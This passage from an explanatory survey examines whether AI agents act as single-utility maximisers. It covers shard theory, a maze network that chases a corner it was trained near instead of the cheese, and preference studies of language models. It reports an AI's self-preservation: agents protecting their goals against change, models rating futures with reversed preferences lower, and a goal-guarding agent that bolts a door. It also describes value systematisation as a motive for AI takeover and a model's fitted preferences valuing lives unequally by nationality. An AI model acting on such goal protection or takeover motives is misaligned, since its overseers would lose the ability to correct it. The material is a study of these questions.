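These assumptions are enough to prove something about what the agent has learned. Give the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two incompatible ways, and its first action shows which one it treats as more likely to succeed. For example, we could let it succeed either by getting a certain result in at most 30 of 100 attempts or by getting it more often than that. By asking many questions of this kind, we can estimate the probability P that an action in one state leads to another state. The error in the estimate is at most

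√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an event with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.2, the error is at most 0.11 at a depth of 51 and 0.011 at a depth of 5,001. With δ = 0.9, the limits at those depths are 0.32 and 0.03. So even an agent that does only a tenth as well as possible must encode an accurate model of its environment in its policy, if it can do this for long enough goals. But Richens and colleagues prove that an optimal agent that pursues only immediate results need not reveal anything about these probabilities.

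They tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed some goals completely, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to them. The average error in the recovered probabilities still fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals, at about the rate the theorem would suggest. The theorem covers only environments that the agent can observe fully. It also shows only that the policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan.

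A utility function can represent any single goal here by assigning 1 to histories that achieve it and 0 to the rest. The best agent then maximises expected utility, although the utility is over histories and isn't discounted. But the definition describes an agent that can pursue many different goals on request. It doesn't specify what the agent does when it has been given no goal, or how much of one goal it would sacrifice for another. It lets us predict a minimum chance of success, but little about which route the agent will take or what else it will do on the way. Two robots with the same δ and n might both get the machine repaired, one by fixing it and the other by fetching the engineer.

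### Valuing what one learns

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, puts a limit on what the agent can believe. Levine sets it beside expected utility theory in a common notation. Updating beliefs exactly requires a sum over every possible hidden state of the world. A panel of 30 hidden switches has about a billion states, but an agent that treats the switches as independent needs only 30 probabilities. An active-inference agent therefore restricts itself to a manageable family of beliefs. After each observation x, it adopts the belief q in this family that minimises the variational free energy:

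F(q, x) = (divergence of q from the exact updated belief) − log(probability the agent gave to x beforehand)

The agent can calculate F without working out the exact updated belief, even though that belief appears in the formula. The last term, including the minus sign, is called the surprise of x. It doesn't depend on q, so minimising F gives the closest available approximation to the exact belief.

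The agent's goal is also a probability distribution, g, over the observations it would like to make. In Levine's example, a creature whose goal distribution is concentrated on a body temperature of 37 °C finds cold surprising and puts on a coat. The agent gives every policy a score, where lower is better:

score = expected sum of −log g(x) − information that the observations are expected to give about hidden states

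Without the last term, this is ordinary expected utility. Each observation x has a reward of log g(x), and the rewards add up without a discount. The last term adds a value for learning. An expected utility maximiser values information only for its usefulness, which it has to work out by planning ahead. Levine describes the information term as a less computationally demanding substitute for that planning.

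Suppose an active-inference agent can watch one of two lamps. The first shows green if a covered coin landed heads and red if it landed tails, and the second shows green or red at random. The agent's goal distribution gives each colour a probability of 0.5, so the expected surprise is log 2 = 0.69 for both lamps. But the first lamp also reveals how the coin landed, and the agent subtracts the value of this information, also 0.69, from the surprise. The first lamp therefore scores 0 and the second 0.69, and the agent watches the first because it prefers lower scores. An agent that added up rewards for colours would expect the same colours from either lamp, so it would be indifferent unless knowing how the coin landed might help it later. The active-inference agent also becomes indifferent once it has learned how the coin landed. Its preference depends on what it knows, so to represent that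 preference with a reward function, we would have to include the agent's beliefs in the state.

The agent will also give up something it wants to learn more. If a third lamp is always green and the goal distribution gives green a probability of 0.7, the lamp connected to the coin scores 0.09 and the green one 0.36, so the agent still watches the coin's lamp, which has the lower score. If green has a probability of 0.9, the scores are 0.51 and 0.11, and the agent prefers the green lamp. Its preference switches at 0.8. A maximiser with unlimited computation and no use for the information would never give up the green lamp. The shortcut therefore produces curiosity that may be useful on average but is sometimes wasted.

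### When a small loss grows

Each of these models allows an agent to fall somewhat short of perfect maximisation. An agent that falls only slightly short may behave almost like a perfect one, but this can depend on whether it can change itself. Omohundro argued that an agent has a reason to protect its goals, since a future self with other goals would not pursue the present ones. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved a version of this in 2016 for perfect maximisers that foresee the effects of modifying themselves and judge those effects by their present utility function. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that the result fails for agents that don't always choose the best action.

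In their model, the agent receives a utility between 0 and 1 at each step and discounts later steps by γ. It chooses a policy whose discounted value is at most ε below the best possible. The policy also decides at each step which policy the agent will use next. From step t onwards, the agent's expected loss, measured from that step, can be as large as

min( ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ) )

The reason is that a loss of L from step t onwards counts as only γ^(t−1) × L at the start. The agent tolerates a loss of ε at the start, so it tolerates a loss of ε/γ^(t−1) at step t. The second number is the most that the agent could ever have, so it can't lose more than that. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the limits are:

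| Step | Largest possible loss from then on |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 11 | 0.29 |
| 21 | 0.82 |
| 31 | 2.36 |
| 45 | 10, which is everything |

Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that loses almost this much. With these numbers, it acts perfectly for 44 steps, replacing its policy at each one, and then gets no reward at any later step. All the reward available from step 45 onwards is worth only 0.097 at the start, so the agent is within 0.1 of the best possible value. With a lower γ, such an agent can stop earning reward sooner, after only five steps at γ = 0.5.

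This loss doesn't require self-modification, since an agent with a fixed policy could also follow a plan to stop after 44 steps. The loss is possible because we judge the agent only from the start. An agent that stayed within 0.1 of the best at every step, judged from that step, could not stop at step 45, because it would then lose 10. But if an agent can replace its policy, its good judgement at the first step doesn't guarantee that its successors will meet the same standard.

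By contrast, mistakes caused by imperfect knowledge don't build up as the agent modifies itself. Tětek and colleagues consider agents that choose perfectly by their own standards but have slightly wrong utilities, beliefs or discount factors. These agents can also lose a lot. With γ = 0.9, an error of up to 0.01 in the utility of each step can cause a loss of up to 0.2, and the paper's bound on the loss from an error of up to 0.01 in the probabilities at each step is 1.65. But these limits are the same at every step, and self-modification doesn't raise them, because such an agent never replaces its policy with one that it considers worse.

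The growing losses are a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect maximiser will deteriorate this way. They assume the agent can change itself without restriction, that nobody corrects it, and that its utilities and beliefs don't depend on whether it has modified itself. They suggest studying agents whose errors are random and usually small, and mention Ortega's model as a candidate.

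The losses matter only to someone who gives the later steps more weight than the discounted sum does. The agent calculates at the start that stopping after 44 steps would reduce the discounted sum by less than 0.1. But its designers may have introduced γ only because planning far ahead takes too much computation, and they may care about the hundredth step as much as the first.

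## Can an agent's goals depend on context and still be goals?

Most models of bounded agents keep the goal fixed and limit how well the agent can pursue it. Some writers on AI object that animals, people and trained machines have no fixed goal. In the LessWrong post *Contra “Strong Coherence”*, DragonGod (2023) calls a system strongly coherent if its decisions approximately maximise the expected value of a single fixed utility function over states. DragonGod argues that no animal fits this description and that powerful AI systems probably won't either.

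DragonGod's main evidence comes from evolution. Natural selection favoured mammals that left more offspring. Fear, play and friendship helped them do so, but mammals seem to value these things for their own sake. DragonGod concludes that selection and training produce agents that repeat whatever thinking worked well in the past, much like the forager that inherited a rule about the third item. DragonGod describes the post as low-confidence speculation.

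The evolutionary example shows that an agent's values can differ from the standard that selected it, but the agent could still have a fixed utility function. Someone who always trades an hour of play for half an hour with a friend, for example, has a single function with one term for play and another for time with friends. Anyone arguing against a fixed function must also claim that such exchange rates change with the situation.

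### Values as learned influences

Shard theory, set out in the post series *Shard Theory* (Pope, Turner and colleagues, 2022), holds that an agent's goals can depend on context and still be goals. Its "shards" are learned influences on decisions that become active in situations like those that formed them. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives an example. When someone sees a friend smile, the brain's reward system responds, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. After many such events, the person has an influence towards friendship that is active only in some contexts.

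We can write the theory as a sum of influences whose weights depend on the context c:

score of an action = w₁(c) × u₁(action) + w₂(c) × u₂(action) + …

Suppose a phone call is worth 2 points for friendship and an hour on a report is worth 3 points for work. At a party, friendship has a weight of 1 and work a weight of 0.2, so the call scores 2 and the report 0.6. At the office the weights are swapped, so the call scores 0.4 and the report 3. If the weights never changed, the weighted sum of points would be an ordinary utility function.

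Shard theory resembles psychologists' account of conditioning, in which an animal learns to respond to a particular cue. In *Shard Theory*, ErisApprentice (2024) compares the theory with psychology and neuroscience, and objects that it leaves out top-down influences in the brain. These influences may make values less tied to the situations in which they were learned. For example, someone who decides to be a more patient parent may become more patient in situations where nobody has rewarded patience.

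Shard theory allows for agents that avoid wasting what they value. DragonGod quotes Turner's description of utility as a measuring stick that helps a person who likes dogs and diamonds plan without wasting resources that could have brought more of both. The person can plan this way on some occasions without having a single utility function that applies in every context.

### What reward does in training

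If values form this way, we can't tell what a trained agent values from its reward function. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning, which adjusts a neural network in response to rewards, will not come to value the reward signal primarily and for its own sake. He adds that reward reinforces the computations that led to it, rather than measuring how good an outcome is. Rewarding a robot for picking up trash strengthens the parts of its network that recognise trash, seek it out and put it away. If all the trash in training was in one kitchen, we can't tell from the reward function whether the robot will also pick up trash in the street.

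The R in the discounted-sum model need not be the training signal, so an agent that doesn't value that signal might still maximise some other function. Turner's argument shows only that we can't assume R is the reward function in the training code.

*When is reward ever the optimization target?* records an objection by the writer Gwern, who argues that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Whether reward is the target depends on the algorithm. One of the two agents at the fork computed its policy from predicted rewards, so it is reasonable to say that it aimed at reward. Turner's claim is more plausible for the other agent, which had only a rule from states to actions. But an agent that starts with such a rule might also learn to predict what its training rewards and to plan for it.

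We could also give up reward as the target and still measure value on a single scale. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx treats rewards as evidence about a hidden quantity that the agent is trying to obtain, while value remains a single number that controls the strength of motivation. For example, someone who wants a doughnut wants it less after reading that it has 600 calories, even though they have received no new reward.

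### Agency in degrees

Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, also separates the objective that designers select for from the goals of the agent itself. He describes agency as a combination of six abilities, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree:

| Trait | What the agent does | What lacking it can look like |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | understands that it is part of the world and affects it | a physics model that leaves itself out of the world it describes |
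| Planning | considers many courses of action, including long ones | a question-answering system that considers only one form of plan |
| Consequentialism | judges plans by their outcomes | a person who keeps a rule whatever the outcome |
| Scale | takes distant and long-term effects into account | an agent that cares only about small-scale events |
| Coherence | is united behind the plan it judges best | a person whose impulses conflict with their considered aims |
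| Flexibility | adapts its plan when circumstances change | an insect that repeats a routine after it has stopped working |

On this account, a context-dependent agent can have goals. A cook who forgets about an unfinished novel on entering the kitchen can still plan a meal, judge the plan by how the food will taste, and find a substitute for a missing ingredient. The cook is less coherent than someone who weighs the novel against the meal, but may have the other traits to the same degree while cooking. Ngo counts even a navigation program as consequentialist to a limited extent, because it sends drivers around congested roads.

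Ngo doubts that it is useful to think of goals as utility functions over states. He suggests describing them in terms of the agent's own concepts, which may refer to outcomes, rules or the agent's own thinking. To predict what the agent will do in a new situation, we would have to know which concepts it has and how they will extend to that situation, and he admits that this looks intractable. The account therefore covers more agents than the discounted-sum model but gives no way to calculate their choices.

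### Cheese or corner

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked for context-dependent goals in a real network. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained it on 100,000 mazes, with a reward of 10 for reaching a piece of cheese that was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When Mini and colleagues put the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner.

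To see whether features of the maze could predict the network's choice, they sampled 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 in which the cheese lay outside the training block and the routes to the cheese and the corner separated at some square. The network reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model was right 82.4 per cent of the time using three distances: the number of steps along the corridors from the square where the routes separate to the cheese, the straight-line distance between those two points, and the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner. The network was less likely to go to the cheese when any of the three was larger.

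Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues different goals in different contexts. But an agent with one fixed reward function could also go to the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others. Suppose that reaching either gives a reward of 1, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the corner is 15 steps away, so its discounted value is 0.21. The agent goes to the cheese if it is 10 steps away, where its value is 0.35, but to the corner if the cheese is 20 steps away, where its value is 0.12.

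Such an agent would care about the number of steps to the cheese but not the straight-line distance, since it can't walk through walls. The best evidence that the network isn't such an agent is therefore that straight-line distance predicted its choice even after allowing for the number of steps. Mini and colleagues take this to mean that seeing cheese nearby activates the pursuit of it. The effect is small, though, because the model used to predict the network's choice was still right 81.7 per cent of the time without this distance. Across 13 networks trained with blocks of different sizes, including the original one, more steps to the cheese made all 13 less likely to go there, but a longer straight line did so in only nine. Mini and colleagues suspect that straight-line distance affects the choice, but they are less confident about it than about the number of steps.

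An agent choosing between two prizes should be equally sensitive to its distance from each. But the number of steps from the separation square to the corner, used by itself, predicted the network's choices no better than always guessing "cheese". This is some further evidence against the simple planner with two prizes, although correlations between the distances might hide an effect.

Mini and colleagues also found that, about halfway through the network, the activity of 11 of the 128 channels marked the position of the cheese. In 200 mazes, they replaced the activity in these channels with activity recorded in another maze. This changed the network's most likely move at the separation square in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese had been somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it had been in the same place. They could often send the network to a place they chose by raising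 one of the 32,768 activation values at that stage, but this worked less well for places far from its usual route to the corner.

In another experiment, the researchers recorded how the network's activity changed when cheese was present and subtracted that change. The network then became less likely to go to the cheese. A similar addition made it more likely to go to the corner, and the two edits did not interfere with each other when combined. Cheese and corner therefore seem to influence the network through partly separate mechanisms. This fits shard theory, but a planner could also represent its two prizes separately before comparing them. The internal evidence is stronger against the idea that the network aims at its training reward, because the corner still attracts it when there is no reward there.

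### The kitchen and the study

The discounted-sum model can represent some context-dependent goals by including the context in the state, which makes the reward function fixed again. For example, a thirsty animal's reward for drinking depends on its water level, which can be part of the state. Shards fit the model only if, before entering a new context, the agent takes into account the values that will be active there.

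Suppose an agent earns 1 per step for cooking in the kitchen and 3 per step for writing in the study. It is in the kitchen with ten steps left, and moving takes two steps that earn nothing. It doesn't discount. A planner over the enlarged state adds up what it will earn in each room, while an agent that acts only on its active goal judges both plans by how much cooking they contain:

| Plan | Value to the planner | Value by the goal active in the kitchen |
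|---|---|---|
| Stay and cook | 10 × 1 = 10 | 10 |
| Move and write | 8 × 3 = 24 | 0 |

Both agents would cook if confined to the kitchen and write if confined to the study, but only the planner moves. They differ in whether a goal that is inactive now counts in the decision.

An agent can give partial weight to a goal that is not active. If the agent in the kitchen gives writing a fraction λ (lambda) of the weight it gives writing in the study, moving is worth 24λ, and the agent moves if λ is above 0.42. At λ = 1 it is the planner, and at λ = 0 it acts only on its active goal.

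Seeing an agent stay in the kitchen once doesn't reveal its λ, because an impatient planner would stay too. To a planner with γ = 0.5, staying is worth 2.0 and moving is worth 1.5. But if writing earns 10 per step instead of 3, moving is worth 5.0 and the planner goes to the study, whereas an agent with λ = 0 stays however much writing earns.

The defender might then say the rewards were wrong and this agent doesn't value writing. We can check by starting it in the study. If it stays there too, the defender can explain this by setting both rewards to 1, so that moving would waste two steps. If we make the move instantaneous, that explanation no longer works, but the defender can still add a one-off dislike of moving.

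We can test for a one-off dislike of moving by paying the agent for each step it spends in the other room, assuming that money is worth the same to it in both. Suppose that with ten steps left, the agent demands 2 per step to leave whichever room it is in. This could be because it has a one-off dislike of moving worth 20, or because its active goal favours the present room by 2 per step. With 100 steps left, an agent with the one-off dislike should leave for anything above 0.2 per step, while an agent that judges by its active goal should still demand 2. If the agent still demands 2, a defender of the reward model can include even more of the past in the state, but the resulting model would fit almost any behaviour.

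### Do contextual values become systematic?

An agent that plans well but judges everything by its current goal has a reason to stop that goal from changing. Suppose its goal is to cook while it is in the kitchen and something else while it is in the study. Someone will carry it from the kitchen to the study after one step, unless it spends that step bolting the kitchen door. By its cooking goal, bolting the door is worth 9 and leaving it open is worth 1, so the agent bolts it. If it ends up in the study anyway, it may spend its time there making sure it never has to cook again. Some defenders of utility functions therefore argue that an agent can't stably use different utility functions in different situations.

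The waste is a reason to change something, but not necessarily to adopt a single function. The agent could stop bolting doors. One reply to DragonGod describes growing coherence as shards learning not to interfere with one another. According to the reply, agents will tend to resolve conflicts they notice between things they care about, but they won't want to become maximisers in every context, because that would mean changing themselves against their present preferences.

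DragonGod asks readers whether they would take a pill that turned them into maximisers of a simple utility function. Many people would refuse because the function would leave out most of what they value. That objection is weaker if the function includes everything the person now values, with suitable exchange rates. In the example, such a pill would turn the agent into the planner. In the kitchen, the agent would refuse the pill because taking it would reduce its cooking from ten steps to none. In a place that activated both goals at full strength, it would accept because it would expect a total of 24 instead of 10. The agent's decision on reflection may therefore depend on where it reflects. Someone who refuses one large change may also accept many small ones, each for its own sake, that together make them more consistent.

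Ngo's *Value systematization* proposes a more specific process, in which an agent learns to represent its earlier values as examples or special cases of simpler, broader values. For example, a child who is afraid of heights, deep water and large dogs may later learn about death and come to see all three fears as fears of dying. Ngo considers this the most plausible way for an artificial general intelligence, a system with broad, human-like abilities, to acquire wide-ranging goals that its designers didn't intend and that give it a reason to take over.

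An agent might systematise its values because two of them conflict and it has no procedure for deciding between them. Reasoning explicitly about values also requires stating them, which usually means simplifying them. But an agent can instead act on whichever value is stronger at the moment, as people often do. Systematisation also need not produce a reward over states. Someone who has separate rules against lying to friends, customers and courts may replace them with a general rule against deception, which concerns how they act as well as what happens afterwards. Systematisation would make the discounted-sum model's fixed reward function more realistic, but would support its other assumptions less.

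Training could push in the same direction. If developers reward the total earned in both rooms, an agent that wanders into the study by chance will often earn more, and training will reinforce the move. This pressure exists only if training includes situations in which the goals compete. The maze network's training put little pressure on it to separate cheese from corner, because the two were always close together. Other networks were trained with larger blocks, up to 15 squares by 15, so cheese and corner could be much further apart. Yet in all of them, cheese further from the corner was still less attractive. This is weak evidence that more varied training doesn't remove the corner's influence, because the test mazes also included cheese in places where it had never appeared during those networks' training.

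Another argument for systematisation is that values that work together achieve more than values that obstruct each other, so a coordinated group could gradually take control of the agent. DragonGod answers that no group stays in control, because the weights of its members change with the context. An agent might also leave its own values alone and build a maximiser. DragonGod replies that people can make sophisticated systems only by training or similar search, and that these methods don't produce maximisers. A commenter answers that one can always put a capable mind inside a loop that evaluates plans by a fixed standard. This would be inefficient at first, but builders could improve it. If so, shard theory could be right about trained agents but be little help in predicting the systems those agents design.

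Evidence about how intelligence relates to coherence in general is hard to interpret. In a survey that the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein published in 2023, experts rated more intelligent entities as less coherent, with a single ant near the coherent extreme and a human near the other. But an ant may seem coherent because its behaviour is simple. If it were moved to an unfamiliar place, it might continue the same routines to no purpose, while a person would find another way to get what they wanted.

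DragonGod asks for demonstrations that systems become more coherent as they are trained for longer or made larger. In the kitchen and study example, developers could test this by training agents for different lengths of time on the same rewards and estimating λ at each stage. If λ rose towards 1 even for pairs of rooms that had never competed in training, that would support systematisation. If the agents got better at cooking and writing while λ stayed low, their capabilities would be growing without their values becoming more systematic. To test Ngo's version, developers could add a third room with a new activity and see whether a simple value that covers cooking and writing predicts what the agent does there.

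## Do present AI agents behave as if they maximised one quantity?

The kitchen and study test needs an agent whose rewards the experimenter controls. Most present AI agents consist of a large language model, which produces text, and software that lets the model act, for example by running programs. No single reward function from training covers everything such an agent may later do. Researchers have instead asked the models what they prefer and checked whether the answers predict anything else. They have also repeated the same task many times to see whether the failures follow a pattern.

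### Fitting a utility function to answers

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 18 open-source and 5 proprietary language models on a list of 500 possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed a model two events at a time and told it to answer only "A" or "B". After asking in both orders, they fitted a utility function that allows for inconsistent answers. Each event x gets an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the model's chance of preferring x to y is

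P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the parrot has an average utility of 1 and property rights an average of 0.5, each with a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot 69 per cent of the time. If the averages differ by 2 and the variances stay the same, it should choose the event with the higher average 98 per cent of the time.

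The fitted function predicted held-out answers more accurately for larger models. Preference cycles became rarer, and in the largest models they appeared in less than 1 per cent of the triples Mazeika and colleagues sampled. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples. The value that larger models gave a gamble was also closer to the expected utility of its prizes, even when they had to estimate the probabilities themselves.

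Another test comes closer to the discounted-sum model. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 short scenarios, each with two starting situations that could lead to either of two endings. If the good ending is worth 1 and the bad one 0, a starting situation with a 70 per cent chance of the good ending should be worth 0.7. Larger models' utilities fitted this pattern better. The fit disappeared when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities instead, which suggests that the models valued the starting situations for what they might lead to.

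The results on delay don't fit a constant γ. Mazeika and colleagues offered models $1,000 now or a different amount after 1 to 60 months, and looked for the delayed amount at which each model was indifferent. Suppose that amount is $2,000 after one year. With a constant γ it should be $4,000 after two years and $32,000 after five, whereas a hyperbolic discounter would need only $3,000 and $6,000. GPT-4o's answers closely followed a hyperbolic curve, and such curves fitted larger models better than smaller ones. The analysis left out models whose answers gave no consistent curve. As with the studies of people, choices made at one time don't show that a model would abandon a plan to wait when the earlier payment came due. The models may also have learned these answers from what people write about money.

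Some of the fitted preferences are disturbing. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny this when asked directly. Larger models were more opposed than smaller ones to AIs gaining power by force. They moderately favoured AIs gaining other kinds of power, but no more than smaller models did. They also gave lower utilities to futures in which their own preferences had reversed, as Omohundro's argument about goal protection would suggest. Mazeika and colleagues caution that this doesn't show that present models actively resist changes to their values.

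### What a forced choice can hide

A model that must answer "A" or "B" can't say that neither option is better. If each pair of events is shown in both orders, an indifferent model will choose each event about half the time, and so will a model that always picks the first option. A model with a preferential gap, which neither prefers one event nor is indifferent between them, may do the same. Mazeika and colleagues treat greater decisiveness as a sign that preferences are becoming complete, but their fitted utility function gives the two events about equal utility in all three cases.

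Thornley's test for a gap is to improve one option slightly and see whether the choice changes. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) use a similar idea to test consistency in *Incoherent Values?*. They took statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote three better and three worse versions of each, making a seven-rung ladder. A ladder about a new medicine might run from one that barely eases symptoms to one that cures the disease. They kept 100 ladders whose order another language model agreed with, and compared every rung with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each. A model with consistent preferences should never choose a higher rung less often than a lower one against the same statement.

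The introduction reports how often all seven rungs passed this test for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with and without reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before answering:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning made every model more consistent, but the largest model was less consistent than the middle one. A larger model therefore isn't always more consistent, though three models from one family are too few to overturn a trend across 23 models.

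The scores also look worse than they are, because a ladder has six steps and one small dip makes the whole ladder fail. If each step had an independent 95 per cent chance of going the right way, about 74 per cent of ladders would pass. With an 80 per cent chance, only 26 per cent would. A utility function could therefore predict most of a model's answers even though many of its ladders fail, so these results don't contradict the good fit that Mazeika and colleagues found. They do matter for predicting what happens when an option improves a little.

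Passing the test doesn't prove that preferences are complete, either. We would expect a model that couldn't compare the medicine with the other statement to choose the medicine half the time on every rung. It would still pass, because its choices would never move in the wrong direction.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested twelve models on choices between investments with different expected returns and risks. They point out that a language model's last step has the form of a random utility model. The language model gives each possible next word or symbol a score and chooses by the rule that Ortega and Braun derived for an agent with an even default. The temperature τ controls how random the choice is and corresponds to 1/β in Ortega and Braun's model. Every model that uses this rule has such scores, so having them doesn't show that a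 model has stable preferences. For that, the scores must also stay the same when irrelevant features of the choice change.

Buchanan and Foster found that the models' rankings were transitive or nearly transitive, and favoured investments with obviously better return or risk. But moving an investment to another place in the list could change its score, and adding a clearly worse third investment could change the gap between the other two scores. A change in the gap matters most when the choice is close. At τ = 1, if the gap shrinks from 3 to 2.5, the chance of choosing the better option falls only from 95 to 92 per cent. If it changes from 0.2 to −0.3, the chance falls from 55 to 43 per cent and the preference reverses. All twelve models were averse to risk, but to different degrees, so different models could choose different investments from the same list.

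### Does a preferred outcome motivate?

A utility function that predicts a model's answers to survey questions does not necessarily guide its other behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues tested whether it does by asking models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. But these answers are still stated preferences, because the models did not have to act on them.

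Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They tested seven newer models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. For each model they fitted four separate utility functions, covering lives saved by country, lives saved by religion, lives saved by animal species, and government policies. These functions predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 0.944 and a minimum of 0.889, so Mazeika and colleagues' basic finding also holds for these newer models.

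Zhou and Ackerman then told the models they were competing to write an essay, a grant abstract, a report on a technical failure or a translation from Chinese. If the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome. That outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three language models judged the two entries without seeing the prize. Across 8,400 such pairs, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, excluding ties (95 per cent confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6). The preferred outcome didn't reliably improve the work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task.

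The same procedure did detect other influences:

| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome or dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Urging the model to do well or not | 76.8% |
| Calling the model "world-class" or "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% |

The models could evidently do better, because urging them on improved their work in 25 of the 28 combinations. They do not seem to have ignored the prize altogether, since their work got worse when winning would fund something harmful. But that effect need not involve the fitted utilities, because Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid.

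A maximiser that cared about lives saved and believed a better essay made the prize more likely should have written better essays for the prizes it preferred. A defender could reply that the models didn't believe the sponsor, or that a trained habit of helping equally well in every task overrode their other preferences. Either reply protects the utility function but makes it less useful for predicting behaviour. Shard theory would explain the result more easily, since a ranking that guides a model's answers when someone asks for its preferences may have little influence while it writes an essay. Zhou and Ackerman also cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which preferences predicted the advice models gave about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks. Some preferences may therefore influence what a model recommends without affecting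 how hard it works.

### Errors that repeat and errors that don't

If an agent consistently pursues the wrong goal, its failures should resemble each other from one attempt to the next. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure how far this is so. The idea goes back to Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who argued that AI could also cause harm by pursuing no consistent goal at all. They divide an agent's error into two parts:

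error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the agent's average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much its results differ from each other. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance.

Suppose a programming agent attempts the same repair many times, and its code passes a certain test in a fraction p of the attempts. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the target is 1 and the average result is p, so

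error = 1 − p
bias² = (1 − p)²
variance = p(1 − p)
share from variance = p

If the agent never passes the test, all its error is bias. If it passes nine times out of ten, 90 per cent of its error is variance.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, o3-mini and o4-mini from OpenAI, and the Qwen3 family of open models. They generally collected at least 30 answers to each question. The tasks included difficult science questions from the GPQA benchmark, repairs to real software from SWE-bench, and questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept being shut down. On one safety question, which they chose as an extreme case, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers almost every time.

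In all these settings, the share of error from variance was higher on tasks where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Longer reasoning usually goes with harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues also compared different attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than the median had a substantially higher share of error from variance than those with less, although their accuracy was about the same. The same was true of software repairs that took more actions. The researchers present these differences in graphs, without a single figure for their size. Changing a setting to let the models reason for longer had a much smaller effect, and slightly reduced the share for every model except Sonnet 4.

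The results on model size are mixed. On easy general-knowledge questions, variance made up a smaller share of error in larger Qwen3 models. On the hardest questions, its share was about the same or higher in larger models, though the researchers call this trend noisy. The share on the hardest questions also tended to rise with size in Gemma 3, but not in Llama 3. Larger models made fewer errors in all three families, so a higher share doesn't mean that variance itself increased.

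Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As network size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers take this to mean that a network learns the right objective before it can pursue it reliably over many steps. The networks made no random choices during the test, so the variance came from different starting points instead of repeated attempts from the same one.

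Combining several answers can remove much of the variance. If bias² and variance are both 0.1, averaging 32 independent answers cuts the variance to about 0.003 and its share of the error from half to 3 per cent. Hägele and colleagues confirmed that combining answers reduces variance, using o4-mini on science questions. This method is less practical for an agent that acts in the world, because the agent often can't undo one attempt before making the next.

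### Variance in results and variance in goals

The LessWrong post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that this measure has little to do with coherence in the ordinary sense. An agent that always gives the same wrong answer counts as perfectly coherent, even if it is too simple to have a goal. And if a highly capable system makes almost no errors, those errors could be nearly all due to variance without making it less effective. On the software tests, an agent that raises its pass rate on every test from 50 to 90 per cent makes a fifth as many errors, but the share of error due to variance rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

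One of the paper's researchers replied that "coherence" had been a confusing word, and that they had measured whether errors are consistent across separate attempts. Another argued that this consistency still matters, because if a powerful system's errors are mostly variance, separate copies of it are less likely to pursue the same unintended goal.

On the software tests, more mistakes don't automatically increase the share of error that is variance, although a commenter called the main finding obvious because harder tasks cause more mistakes. If the agent passed every test less often, the share would fall. Suppose that on a short task it always passes nine tests and never passes the tenth. All its error is then bias. If on a longer task it passes each of ten tests 80 per cent of the time, 80 per cent of its error is variance. The finding therefore concerns how failures are distributed as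 well as how many there are.

The implications for goals are less clear. A chess player may try to win every game and still win only half of them. Someone playing the best strategy in rock, paper, scissors will vary their moves, and another commenter pointed out that the measure could count this as incoherence. Conversely, a model that misremembers a formula will repeat the same mistake without having any unintended goal. Ortega and Braun's agent, which maximises utility minus a penalty for thinking, also chooses at random among its options. High variance is therefore evidence against exact maximisation, but not against a fixed utility function combined with random slips.

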